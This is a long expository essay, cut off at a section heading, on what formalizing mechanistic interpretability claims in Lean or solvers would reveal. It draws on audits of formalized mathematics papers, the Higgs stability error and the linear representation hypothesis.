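# What formalizing interpretability claims would reveal about their hidden assumptions

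## What interpretability claims say, and what it means to formalize one

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by describing parts inside the network and what they do. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, researchers work backwards to a description a person can read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits this work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

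Interpretability claims are mostly ordinary sentences supported by experiments. Formalizing one means stating every object, range and condition exactly enough that a proof or a computation could settle whether the claim is true. Mathematicians who formalize their own theorems sometimes find conditions that nobody had written down. Interpretability researchers have at least as much reason to look for such conditions, because their field has no agreed standard for judging whether someone has a mechanistic interpretation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024) observed.

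### The parts of a transformer

Most of the claims concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, and each block adds something to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write block k as

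H′ₖ = Hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Hₖ₋₁),  Hₖ = H′ₖ + MLPₖ(H′ₖ)

where H has one column per token. The attention layer, Attn, moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP layer, applies a nonlinear function to each token separately. All the numbers that appear along the way for a given input are the network's activations. At the end, a last matrix converts the final token's vector into one score for each word in the vocabulary. The score is a logit, and a higher logit makes that word a more probable continuation.

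An attention layer is a sum of attention heads, and each head has two separable halves. Its "QK" matrix sets how much weight one token gives to each earlier token. Its "OV" matrix sets what the head writes into the residual stream, given the tokens it attends to. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

### Four kinds of claim

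A feature claim links something inside the network to a property of the input. The standard example is a neuron or direction that "fires for the Golden Gate Bridge". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" for both the internal thing and the bridge. If the feature is the bridge, the claim is that some internal direction represents it. Definitions of a feature also differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) requires that a feature cannot be broken into simpler independent factors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) calls any subspace of the network's representation a feature and leaves its meaning to further evidence.

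Superposition is the claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Researchers proposed this partly because single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Bereska and Gavves illustrate it with a toy network that compresses five features into two numbers and then reconstructs all five. Five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so each feature interferes slightly with the others, but this causes little error if few of them are active at once.

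A circuit claim is a claim that a subset of a model's components accounts for a behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and identified 26 attention heads as responsible. They tested this by ablation, replacing the output of the other heads with its average over similar sentences and measuring how much of the behaviour survived.

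An algorithm claim goes further and gives the steps. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face), which was found to use a strategy based on Fourier transforms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Two different algorithms can agree on every output, so an algorithm claim, unlike a circuit claim, needs explanatory faithfulness.

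### Three grades of formalization

The lowest grade is an exact definition. Ladner and Althoff give one for stand-in networks, the simpler networks from which researchers often read features. A stand-in is δ-equivalent to a layer of the original network on a set of inputs if, for every input in the set, no coordinate of the two outputs differs by more than δ. This expresses faithfulness as a number, but some vagueness remains because they call a stand-in faithful if δ is "sufficiently small".

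A pen-and-paper theorem adds an argument that a conclusion follows from listed hypotheses, for human readers to check. In the highest grade, a machine does the checking, using either a proof assistant or a solver. A proof assistant such as Lean takes a proof written by a person or an AI system and accepts it only if every step follows from stated definitions and axioms. Authors can build on theorems that others have already formalized, which number more than 270,000 according to Lean (2026). A solver such as Z3 takes a statement in a restricted logical language and, without being given a proof, either proves it or returns a counterexample. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check circuit claims, such as whether an extracted circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program throughout a declared domain.

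Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, go through all three grades. They define the head complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of attention heads a one-layer model needs to represent it. They then derive a theorem that gives this number exactly for a family of functions, and check the result in Lean. An AI model found the proofs, but they report that stating the question precisely took considerable human effort.

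A claim, its formal statement and the proof of that statement are three different things. A theorem in Lean has a name, a list of hypotheses and a conclusion, followed by the proof. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains its Lean theorems by printing the statements without the proofs, which is reasonable because readers don't need the proof to judge whether a theorem matches what the paper says. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement captures the claim, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses. A statement that fails to capture the claim is a misformalization. Lean also doesn't check whether a statement was worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

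One complication in interpretability is that the explanation may be in the proof rather than in the statement it proves. The slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability* consider statements of the form "model M scores above b on average", which mention no mechanism. One can prove such a statement by running the model on every input, or by a much shorter argument that uses how the model works. The slides propose measuring how much of the mechanism someone has understood by how short their proof is.

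### What could settle a claim

How far up these grades a claim can go depends on what it is about.

A theorem can settle a claim about an idealised architecture. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that their one-layer model needs exactly n heads to tell whether the number of ones among n bits is odd or even. This claim involves only mathematical objects, and the theorem covers all possible weights. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) argues that such self-contained results about toy models should increasingly come with a Lean check. However, these results are further removed from working systems. The model in the head-count theorem has no MLP layers, and a theorem about what some choice of weights could do does not show which weights training will find.

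A claim about one trained network on a finite set of inputs can in principle be settled by computation, because the weights are fixed and one can run the network on every input and count the results. Wang and colleagues defined such a set of sentences with 15 templates, filled with names, places and objects from lists. They sampled 100,000 sentences and found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. This is an estimate for the whole set, and an exact figure would require running the network on every sentence. The number of sentences grows quickly with the length of the lists, and 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects would already give about 59 million.

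Some claims about a trained network cover a continuous region of inputs, which nobody can check one by one. Network verifiers can still bound the network's behavior across such a region, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses them to find circuits that provably agree with the model throughout it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this kind of work is still limited to small models. Ladner and Althoff obtain certified bounds (limits proved for every input in a stated set) inside language models, but only for one layer at a time, because their verifiers cannot yet track a set of inputs through the whole network.

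Other claims are about trained networks in general, such as the claim that language models represent concepts as directions, or that they use superposition. These claims can't be proved, because "trained network" covers whatever people happen to build, on whatever data. Formalization can still make them precise by fixing which networks, which measurement and how large an effect, but experiments have to test them. One can prove things about a simplified training process, but the subject is then an idealised object again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability as the study of formal objects by empirical methods, and say its researchers are not primarily interested in proving theorems. That seems right, but it also means that the wording of a claim can drift, without anyone noticing, from the one network somebody tested to transformers in general.

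### One sentence taken apart

The claim "this head copies the name that appears once" shortens what Wang and colleagues say about three heads in GPT-2 small (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which they call Name Mover Heads. In the example about the store, John appears twice and Mary once, and these heads push the model towards predicting "Mary".

The first step is to specify which inputs the sentence covers. The original experiments used single-token names in sentences built from the 15 templates. The phrase "the name that appears once" also presupposes that there is exactly one such name. It doesn't refer to any name in the sentences that Wang and colleagues used for their averages, because three different names appear once in each. The range of inputs might also be too narrow. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that, in the larger GPT-2 medium, part of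 this circuit amounts to a more general procedure for copying from a list of options.

"Copies" is harder. Wang and colleagues offer three measurements that could each serve as its definition:

- The heads attend to the right name, with an average weight of 0.59.
- The more a head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81).
- If one takes the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applies the head's OV matrix and converts the result to logits, the name is usually among the top five. The share of cases where this happens is the copy score.

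The copy score makes no reference to how often a name appears. It simulates a head that attends perfectly to a given name, and "John" can pass as easily as "Mary". What steers these heads away from "John" is a different group, the S-Inhibition Heads, which act on them from earlier layers. So the sentence joins a fact about one head's OV matrix to a fact about the heads upstream of it, and the second fact can fail while the first still holds. A formal version needs two statements:

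1. For at least 95% of pairs of a sentence x in D and a name n in x, n is among the top five tokens when the head's OV matrix acts on n's residual stream.
2. For at least q% of sentences x in D, the head's attention from the last token to the unrepeated name exceeds its attention to both occurrences of the repeated name together.

Here D is the finite set of template sentences with exactly one unrepeated name, and a full run would supply q.

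Read literally, "copies" means "always copies", so a single name outside the top five would refute it. All three heads score above 95% on 1,000 samples, which supports "nearly always copies". Averages support even weaker claims, since a head with a mean attention of 0.59 may attend mostly to something else in some sentences.

The last thing to specify is the comparison. These heads stand out from the average head, which has a copy score below 20%, but *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found other name-copying heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had not classified. It also found that the known ones carry out many other relations. If the sentence means that the model answers "Mary" because of this head, the comparison is with the same network minus the head, and one must specify whether the head is replaced with zero, an average, or a value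 from another sentence. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Movers, backup heads took over the copying, so a test that removes only the Name Movers can understate what they normally contribute.

### Five outcomes

Once someone has written and settled the exact statement, there are five possible outcomes for the original claim. The examples from mathematics come from *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a system that turns research papers into Lean with the authors' help.

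1. The claim stands as said. For one paper on optimal transport, the system proved all twelve results as printed.
2. The claim stands with added conditions. Whatever the authors needed and did not state is a hidden assumption. *PaperFormalizer* lists every hypothesis of a theorem and marks those missing from the paper's text. For the name sentence, "exactly one unrepeated name" would be such an entry.
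3. The claim must be restated as a numerical bound, as when "copies" becomes "in the top five for at least 95% of cases".
4. The claim has no fixed truth value until someone chooses a definition. Joshi and colleagues give the question "What does this head do?" as a case where the target of inference stays implicit.
5. The claim is false. In a paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two for which no repair keeps the claim.

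The same sentence can have different outcomes under different definitions, so the choice of definition comes first. Deciding whether a claim is false or only needs added conditions also takes judgement, because almost any claim becomes true with enough conditions. A claim counts as false when the conditions needed to make it true remove what its authors meant. An exact statement that nobody has proved or refuted has no outcome yet.

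### No formalized sample yet

Nobody appears to have formalized the claims in a sample of interpretability papers and counted the outcomes, though similar work exists in other fields. *Paper2Lean* (2026) formalized 20 papers in mathematical optimization, and an expert audit judged 473 of the 494 resulting items faithful to their source.

The closest work in interpretability is two audits of wording. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found no section stating the assumptions behind causal claims in any of ten hand-picked papers or thirty others. For the thirty, their coders saw only the abstracts and basic details, where such a section would hardly show up. A claim can also be true even if the paper doesn't state its assumptions. Joshi and colleagues had language models code 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of them, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports,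 or 47% with more lenient coding of conventional phrases such as "the circuit". They say this measures how claims read, not whether the findings are correct.

Formal work has begun in theoretical interpretability, with the Lean theorems on attention heads and on sparse autoencoders (networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a learned dictionary). The Manifund project *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* seeks funding for more. These theorems are new and were chosen because they looked provable, so they are a poor guide to how the existing literature would fare. To estimate that, we have to draw on what formalization has exposed in mathematics, on the partial formal work about networks, and on experiments that test the conditions interpretability papers left out.

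## What formalizing mathematics has exposed, and how often

People who put a published theorem into a proof assistant often find a fault in the printed version, usually a small one. Measuring how common and how small these faults are requires first sorting them by kind. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026), which presents a set of language model agents that check statistics papers, offers a workable scheme. For each numbered result, the agents translate the statement and the paper's own proof into Lean, step by step. If a step fails, they look for the reason there instead of searching for another proof. Another agent must check each suspected fault before it is recorded, if possible against a counterexample proved in Lean.

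### Five kinds of fault

She and Wang sort the faults on the paper's side into five classes:

- **False statement:** the printed conclusion has a counterexample.
- **Failed argument:** the reason given for a step doesn't hold, though the conclusion may still be true.
- **Missing assumption:** a step needs a hypothesis that the authors didn't state and that doesn't follow from what they did state.
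- **Uncovered case:** the conclusion is true, but the authors skipped some range or case.
- **Ambiguous object:** a term has several readings, and the conclusion depends on which one the reader picks.

To test the kit, She and Wang wrote four short papers and planted faults in them. One of these papers contains the lemma that the sample variance s² of n numbers is never larger than the mean of their squares:

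s² ≤ (1/n) Σ xᵢ²

The sample variance divides the sum of squared deviations from the mean by n − 1, but the planted proof divides it by n. The lemma is false for the data (1, −1), which have mean 0, because s² = (1 + 1)/1 = 2 while the right-hand side is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The same test paper then uses the lemma to show that s² ≤ 2 whenever every xᵢ lies between −1 and 1. This corollary is true, because the correct bound is n/(n − 1), which never exceeds 2, but its proof fails because it relies on the false lemma.

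It takes judgement to assign a fault to a class and to tell a fault from an ordinary omission. Another planted lemma states that p(1 − p)/n is positive for p in "the unit interval", which is true if the interval excludes 0 and 1 and false if it includes them. The agents recorded that as an ambiguity. But when a proof divided by s without treating the case s = 0, they filled it in themselves, as any careful reader would, and recorded no fault. No result in any run ended up in the "uncovered case" class.

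KAPPA also found a gap in a real paper. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution, and it is geometrically ergodic if its samples approach that distribution exponentially fast. In 2019 Livingstone, Betancourt and colleagues stated that the method lacks this property for a certain family of distributions whenever a parameter β is above 2. They called this "a direct consequence" of an earlier theorem. But the theorem relies on a condition that compares gradients at points whose distances from the origin differ by a factor of two. The agents proved in Lean that this condition fails for every β between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.585), and holds from there on. The corollary is still true for β between 2 and log₂ 6, but the 2019 proof didn't establish it there.

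The authors had already found the same gap. Their correction of September 2026 gives the same range and closes the gap by using a factor of three instead of two. The agents found the gap independently, since they had no access to the correction and it appeared after their models' training data ended. But She and Wang knew about the correction when they chose the paper and which of its results to check, which makes this an easier test than checking a whole paper.

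These classes don't exactly match the five outcomes for a claim. A missing assumption corresponds to "stands with added conditions", and an ambiguous object to "no fixed truth value until a definition is chosen". A failed argument has no corresponding outcome, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it is wrong. Once someone finds a correct proof, the claim stands as said.

### The counts

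She and Wang ran the kit on three published papers, covering 23 results. The agents recorded faults in 13 of them: three false statements, six failed arguments and four missing assumptions. They found the published error in each paper, plus nine faults that do not appear in any correction. She and Wang confirmed those nine by hand.

One of the false statements was serious enough that its authors published a correction. Henzi and Ziegel had constructed e-values, measures of evidence that should average at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. They stated that this bound holds under any rule for deciding when to stop collecting data. The agents built a counterexample from a single fair coin, in which the average is 5/4. Most of the nine new faults are much less serious. For example, several lemmas in a paper on heavy-tailed distributions fail only for a variable that always equals zero,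 because the condition that excludes this case appears in a definition but not in the lemmas.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) covers the main results of 50 recent papers from one of the top journals in pure mathematics. The team wrote the theorem statements, without their proofs, in Lean by hand and then had AI models audit them. In 7 of the 50 papers, the audit found that a theorem was false as printed because a condition was missing. Human reviewers had already caught slips in two more papers, one of them a typo that put "least" instead of "greatest".

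Nearly all of these conditions are trivial. Bhargava's theorem on the Galois groups of random integer polynomials needs n ≥ 3. The theorem by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao on Marton's conjecture needs a set to be nonempty, and an inequality by Guth and Maynard may fail at T = 1. When Browning and colleagues found such problems during manual review, they checked with the authors that the extra hypotheses left the intended result unchanged. By early October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements in their corrected form.

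*PaperFormalizer* checked proofs as well as statements in three of its authors' own papers. Its authors had to revise 5 of 7 results in the paper on treatment effects in extreme events, 15 of 29 in the paper on neural causal models, and none of the 12 in the paper on optimal transport.

The treatment-effects paper shows that "needed revision" can mean a large error in a central result. Its main formula expresses the effect of a treatment, when some unobserved noise is extreme, as a product of two limits that can be estimated from data. The proof requires treatment to be unrelated to the potential outcomes once both the observed covariates and the noise are fixed, but the paper's assumptions guarantee this only when the covariates alone are fixed. The reviewing agent constructed an example that satisfies every stated assumption and in which the formula gives 3/2, twice the true effect of 3/4.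 The revised paper keeps the formula and adds the missing condition, along with three smaller ones. It also states weaker results elsewhere, including a slower rate of convergence for one of its estimators.

Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, reports on 20 fully formalized papers in economics and computer science, 14 of which he wrote or co-wrote. He found no "fatal" mistakes, but he did find several minor, patchable bugs, some unstated assumptions, and some true theorems with incorrect proofs, which the language model replaced with new proofs. In one paper, a strict inequality held only if certain success probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Garg doesn't say how many results were affected. His finding of no fatal mistakes also depends on AI-written translations of the theorems, only a few of which humans have checked.

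### A false theorem about the Higgs potential

In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) found that the main theorem on stability in a standard physics reference was false. The reference is a 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel on the two-Higgs-doublet model, which adds a second Higgs doublet (a field with two complex components) to the one in the Standard Model of particle physics. The paper gives a criterion for when the model's potential, which assigns an energy to every pair of field values, is bounded from below. A usable model needs this bound because otherwise the energy could fall without limit. Tooby-Smith had chosen the result for a library of formalized physics because it looked easy to formalize and unlikely to contain an error.

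Except where both fields are zero, one can write the potential as

V = K₀ J₂(k) + K₀² J₄(k)

Here K₀ > 0 measures the overall size of the fields, and k is a three-component vector of length at most 1 that describes how the two fields relate to each other. V is bounded from below if there is a single number c such that c ≤ V for every K₀ and k.

The 2006 criterion requires, for each k separately, that J₄(k) > 0, or that J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0. For a fixed k, V has a lower bound as K₀ grows if and only if this condition holds. But a lower bound for each k doesn't guarantee a single lower bound for all k. If J₂ is negative and J₄ positive, the lowest value of V for that k is −J₂²/(4J₄), which can drop without limit as k approaches a point where J₄ is zero.

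Tooby-Smith gives a potential where this happens. It has J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only if k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must be 0 because k has length at most 1. So J₂ is 0 there too, and the potential meets the criterion. Now take k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) for a small angle θ. The lowest value of V for this k is

−sin²θ / (4(1 − cos θ)²) ≈ −1/θ²

This is about −100 for θ = 0.1 and about −10,000 for θ = 0.01, so no single c lies below all of these values. The mistake is swapping two quantifiers. Under the criterion, for every k there is some c, whereas stability requires one c that works for every k.

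Tooby-Smith's own criterion requires a single constant c ≥ 0, shared by every k, such that J₄ is never negative and J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative. The 2006 criterion is still a necessary condition, and it fails only for potentials on the border between stable and unstable. Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work, since many physicists look only at the quartic part of the potential.

He also notes that this was one of the first physics research papers anyone tried to formalize, and worries that many others contain similar errors. One paper is weak evidence for that. But he wasn't looking for a mistake when he chose it, so in that respect it is better evidence about ordinary papers than the three that She and Wang chose because they had known corrections.

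### A gap in the foundations of crystalline cohomology

Mathematicians at Imperial College London and elsewhere have been formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles's original proof draws on crystalline cohomology, which relies on divided powers, operations that behave like xⁿ/n! in number systems where one can't always divide by n!. Sometimes the division works anyway. In the p-adic integers, for a prime p, one can't always divide by p, but pⁿ/n! is still a p-adic integer because n! contains at most n factors of p.

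In general, one needs a universal divided power algebra, which is roughly the most general system that has such operations. The algebra is easy to define, but it is hard to prove that it has the operations it should. *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025) reports that the construction Norbert Roby published in 1965 contained a mistake. According to a *New Scientist* article that Wheeler (2024) quotes on a mailing list, Chambert-Loir came across an error while translating material for the Fermat project, and mathematicians quickly fixed it.

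Berthelot and Ogus had already published a sketch of a different proof that avoids the problem. That may be why the mistake did no damage. Most arithmetic geometers use only the result, which is true, without examining the construction. A full account of the construction takes more than 100 pages, so few would have had a reason to go through it. Formalizers can't skip it, and at the end of 2025 Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández were still working towards the hard part of Roby's theorem.

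Fermat's Last Theorem itself was never in serious doubt, and it now has a complete Lean proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents produced the proof in eleven days in August 2026, following the argument of Wiles and Taylor.

### A proof that passed

Formalization can also confirm a proof that its author doubts. Peter Scholze worked out a central theorem of condensed mathematics, a proposed new foundation for topology, almost entirely in his head during one week in July 2019. The argument was so complicated that he wasn't sure of it afterwards, and in 2020 he asked the Lean community to check it. By the end of May 2021, about a dozen mathematicians had formalized the part that worried him most, and Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* reports that Lean verified his work as "100% correct". She and Wang list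 the theorem among the large results that people have since formalized completely.

In these three cases, the proof that its author distrusted was right, the physics theorem that looked safe was false, and the old construction that people used without reading contained a mistake. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a result's reputation is a weak guide to whether formalization will confirm it.

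### Why the counts are not a base rate

These figures don't measure the share of mathematical results that contain an error, mainly because of how each team chose its papers.

| Count | How the papers came in | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| She and Wang: faults in 13 of 23 results | Each paper had a public correction, and Lean's library covered most of its mathematics | Papers with no known error |
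| Browning and colleagues: a missing condition in 7 of 50 papers | The team began with the theorems that are easiest to state in Lean | Wrong proofs, and faults in lemmas |
| *PaperFormalizer*: revisions to 5 of 7, 15 of 29 and 0 of 12 results | The authors used three of their own papers | Papers by anyone else |
| Garg: no fatal error in 20 papers | 14 are his own, and six are prominent papers by others | How many results had minor faults |

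The way papers were selected biases the figures in different directions. She and Wang's share is bound to be high, since every paper they chose had at least one known error. The *Annals* share is probably too low for whole papers, because a theorem with a correct statement passes even if its proof is broken. It is also weak evidence about the journal's harder subjects, because 36 of the 50 statements come from the 40 papers that Browning and colleagues rated easiest to state, and none come from the 74 papers with the two hardest ratings. For authors who check their own work, the bias could go either way. They know what they meant and can repair a statement quickly, but they may also choose papers they already trust or already doubt.

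The counts also use different units. One fault can spread through a paper, so five faulty results need not mean five mistakes. In the treatment-effects paper, the errors came from two results, the central formula and a lemma about estimating the tail, although some later proofs had errors of their own. Counting by paper ignores how many results each paper contains, and a paper with 29 results has many more chances to contain a fault than a paper with one.

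The largest problem is that "needs revision" doesn't distinguish errors by severity. It covers both a failure to state that a set is nonempty and a formula that is wrong by a factor of two. The teams also have different standards for what to count. KAPPA's agents ignore an omission if every careful reader would fill it in the same way, while Browning and colleagues list the nonempty set as a slip, so the same paper could get quite different scores from the two teams.

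Despite the different designs of these projects, main results usually survive in most of them, often with added conditions. Most of the *Annals* theorems needed no change, and the rest mostly needed a line that their authors took for granted. *PaperFormalizer* refuted two results beyond repair, but neither is a main result of its paper. Garg found nothing fatal, and the central theorems in two of She and Wang's three papers are true despite faulty proofs. The Higgs criterion is the clearest exception. It was attractive mainly because one could check each k separately, without looking for a shared constant, but the correct criterion doesn't allow that.

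### Would interpretability papers show the same faults?

All of these projects started from texts that were already divided into parts. *PaperFormalizer* begins by splitting a paper into definitions, assumptions, lemmas and theorems. KAPPA gives a verdict on each numbered result, and Browning and colleagues could take each main theorem directly from the text. Most interpretability papers are not divided this way. Wang and colleagues describe in prose what a group of attention heads does and support the description with several measurements, but they don't use any one measurement to define what the heads do. Someone would have to write theorems for such a paper before anyone could run KAPPA on it.

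Without such a sample, what follows is inference from the mathematical cases.

Wrong lemmas should be rare in interpretability papers because most of these papers have few lemmas. The exceptions are theoretical papers, such as those on how many attention heads a task requires. These have numbered theorems and proofs, so the lessons from formalizing mathematics should apply to them fairly directly. In an experimental paper, the nearest thing to a failed argument is an experiment that doesn't support the conclusion, and a proof assistant can't detect that.

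The most common fault in interpretability claims will probably be a missing definition. Even in mathematics, much depends on interpretations that nobody wrote down. *PaperFormalizer* had to make 94 of them explicit for the seven results of the treatment-effects paper, or about 13 per result. Only the authors could answer four further questions, such as whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size. Browning and colleagues were surprised to find the same problem in the *Annals*. In some fields, authors write "solution" of a differential equation or "Fourier transform" without saying which of several standard definitions they mean, and the rest of the paper doesn't always settle it.

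She and Wang provide some evidence against this, because they recorded an ambiguity in only one of their 23 published results. They record an ambiguity only if the truth of the conclusion depends on it, so the low count suggests that most unstated readings in mathematics are harmless, presumably because people in the same field would choose the same one. Interpretability researchers have fewer shared conventions, even for a word as basic as "feature", so a larger share of their unstated readings should change whether the claim is true.

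Missing assumptions should be common in interpretability too, and adding them would probably narrow the claims more. In mathematics, the missing condition usually excludes only a degenerate case, such as an empty set or n = 2. For the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, the corresponding condition is that the input comes from one of 15 sentence templates. Adding it may well make the claim true, but would exclude nearly all English text. A verdict of "stands with added conditions" would therefore be much less reassuring for a claim like this than for a theorem in the *Annals*.

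The Higgs error is also easy to repeat in ordinary language. "A small circuit accounts for this behaviour" could mean that for every prompt, some small set of components accounts for the output, or it could make the much stronger claim that the same small set does so for every prompt. An experiment that reports an average over many prompts establishes neither. Anyone who wrote the claim in Lean would have to order the quantifiers and would notice that there was a choice.

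Interpretability claims have had a kind of test that many lemmas never get. Anyone who doubts that a head copies names can run the network and look, whereas Roby's mistake went unnoticed for decades because few people had a reason to read his proof. We should therefore expect fewer interpretability claims that are plainly false on the inputs used to test them. These tests are less likely to expose missing definitions and conditions, because researchers choose their measurements and inputs to fit the interpretation they already have in mind. The audit of causal wording by Joshi and colleagues is consistent with this.

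Interpretability claims may also be harder to repair than mathematical ones. *PaperFormalizer* leaves it to a paper's authors to say what a doubtful statement means, and Browning and colleagues wrote to the authors when they couldn't tell. This works because a mathematician usually had one meaning in mind. An interpretability researcher may never have had to decide which of three measurements "copies" refers to, and each could lead to a different verdict.

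## Claims that concepts are directions and share dimensions

Much interpretability research rests on two claims about how networks represent concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a high-level concept, such as whether a text is in French, as a direction in the space of its activations. The superposition hypothesis is that these directions can outnumber the dimensions of that space if they are nearly perpendicular. Theorists have stated both claims more precisely than most other claims in the field, and each has several versions that are not equivalent.

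### Three meanings of "direction"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things researchers mean when they call a concept a direction:

- The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man", and likewise for all similar pairs.
- A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, measures the concept.
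- Adding a fixed "steering" vector to the activations changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They make all three precise at a language model's output, where the model represents the text x as a vector λ(x) and each word y in its vocabulary as a vector γ(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

A concept, for Park and colleagues, is a two-valued factor that can change while everything else stays the same. They specify it through counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that factor. The concept male/female has the direction g if, for every such pair,

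γ("queen") − γ("king") = αg

where α is positive and can differ from pair to pair. The measuring sense follows in one step. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" after a text x are

λ(x)·γ("queen") − λ(x)·γ("king") = α λ(x)·g

so a probe that computes λ(x)·g measures the concept.

A steering vector s is a different object, because we add it to λ(x), not to the word vectors. Adding cs changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by cα s·g, so s·g must be positive for "queen" to gain on "king". The steering vector must also have a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of male/female, such as upper and lower case, so that the odds of "King" against "king" stay the same.

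### When the three meanings agree

A concept therefore has one vector for measuring and another for steering. Calling them the same direction requires a way to match vectors from the two spaces, which an inner product (a rule for computing lengths and angles) provides. Park and colleagues prove that the two vectors match under any inner product that makes concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary independently. If the vectors have d dimensions, the theorem requires each concept to have d − 1 others that can vary independently of it, and the directions of all d concepts must together span the space. They examined 27 concepts in a LLaMA-2 model with 4,096 dimensions, where the theorem requires 4,095 others for each concept.

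The ordinary dot product has no special status, because two networks can behave identically even if the angles between their feature vectors differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to its activations if a text is about cats and (1, 1) if it is happy. These vectors are 45 degrees apart, but a later layer can read both features perfectly, because the probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) gives the reverse. Another network could use the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) for both writing and reading, and every reading would be the same. The paper also proves that a feature's writing and reading vectors can be almost perpendicular to each other, unless one limits their lengths.

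Researchers often use the cosine of the angle between two directions to show whether concepts are related. The cosine depends on the inner product, so such a claim has no fixed truth value until someone justifies a choice of inner product. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, want authors to state which changes of coordinates would leave their claim intact. Sometimes the architecture settles this. In an attention layer, multiplying all the query vectors by an invertible matrix and the key vectors by its inverse transpose can change the angles between query vectors but doesn't change any output, so those angles are not determined by what the model computes. This leaves the residual stream unchanged, so it doesn't rule out claims about angles there.

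Whether a concept has a direction at all depends less on such choices. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property, so does every model with the same output probabilities.

Yao and colleagues also show how a single study can use "direction" in more than one sense. Arditi and colleagues subtracted one average activation from another to obtain a "refusal direction". In one intervention they added this vector at its full length, and in another they removed the component of the activations along it, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Both interventions worked. The first result is evidence about a displacement of a certain size and the second is evidence about a line, but Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for one object.

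In LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found good support for the subspace version. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lined up with the concept's average direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Steering also worked. After "Long live the", a small push along the male/female direction made "Queen" the most probable next word, and a larger push removed "king" from the top five.

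Park and colleagues' definition requires every pair to be exactly parallel, though, and they expect this to hold only approximately in practice. Read literally, the claim would fail for LLaMA-2. The experiment instead supports a claim about how closely the pairs align. The method also depends on having pairs. "King" has an obvious counterpart, but it's hard to think of a word that differs from "Golden Gate Bridge" only in not being the bridge. Park and colleagues also don't cover a model's intermediate layers, where researchers report finding most features.

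### Concepts that need more than one direction

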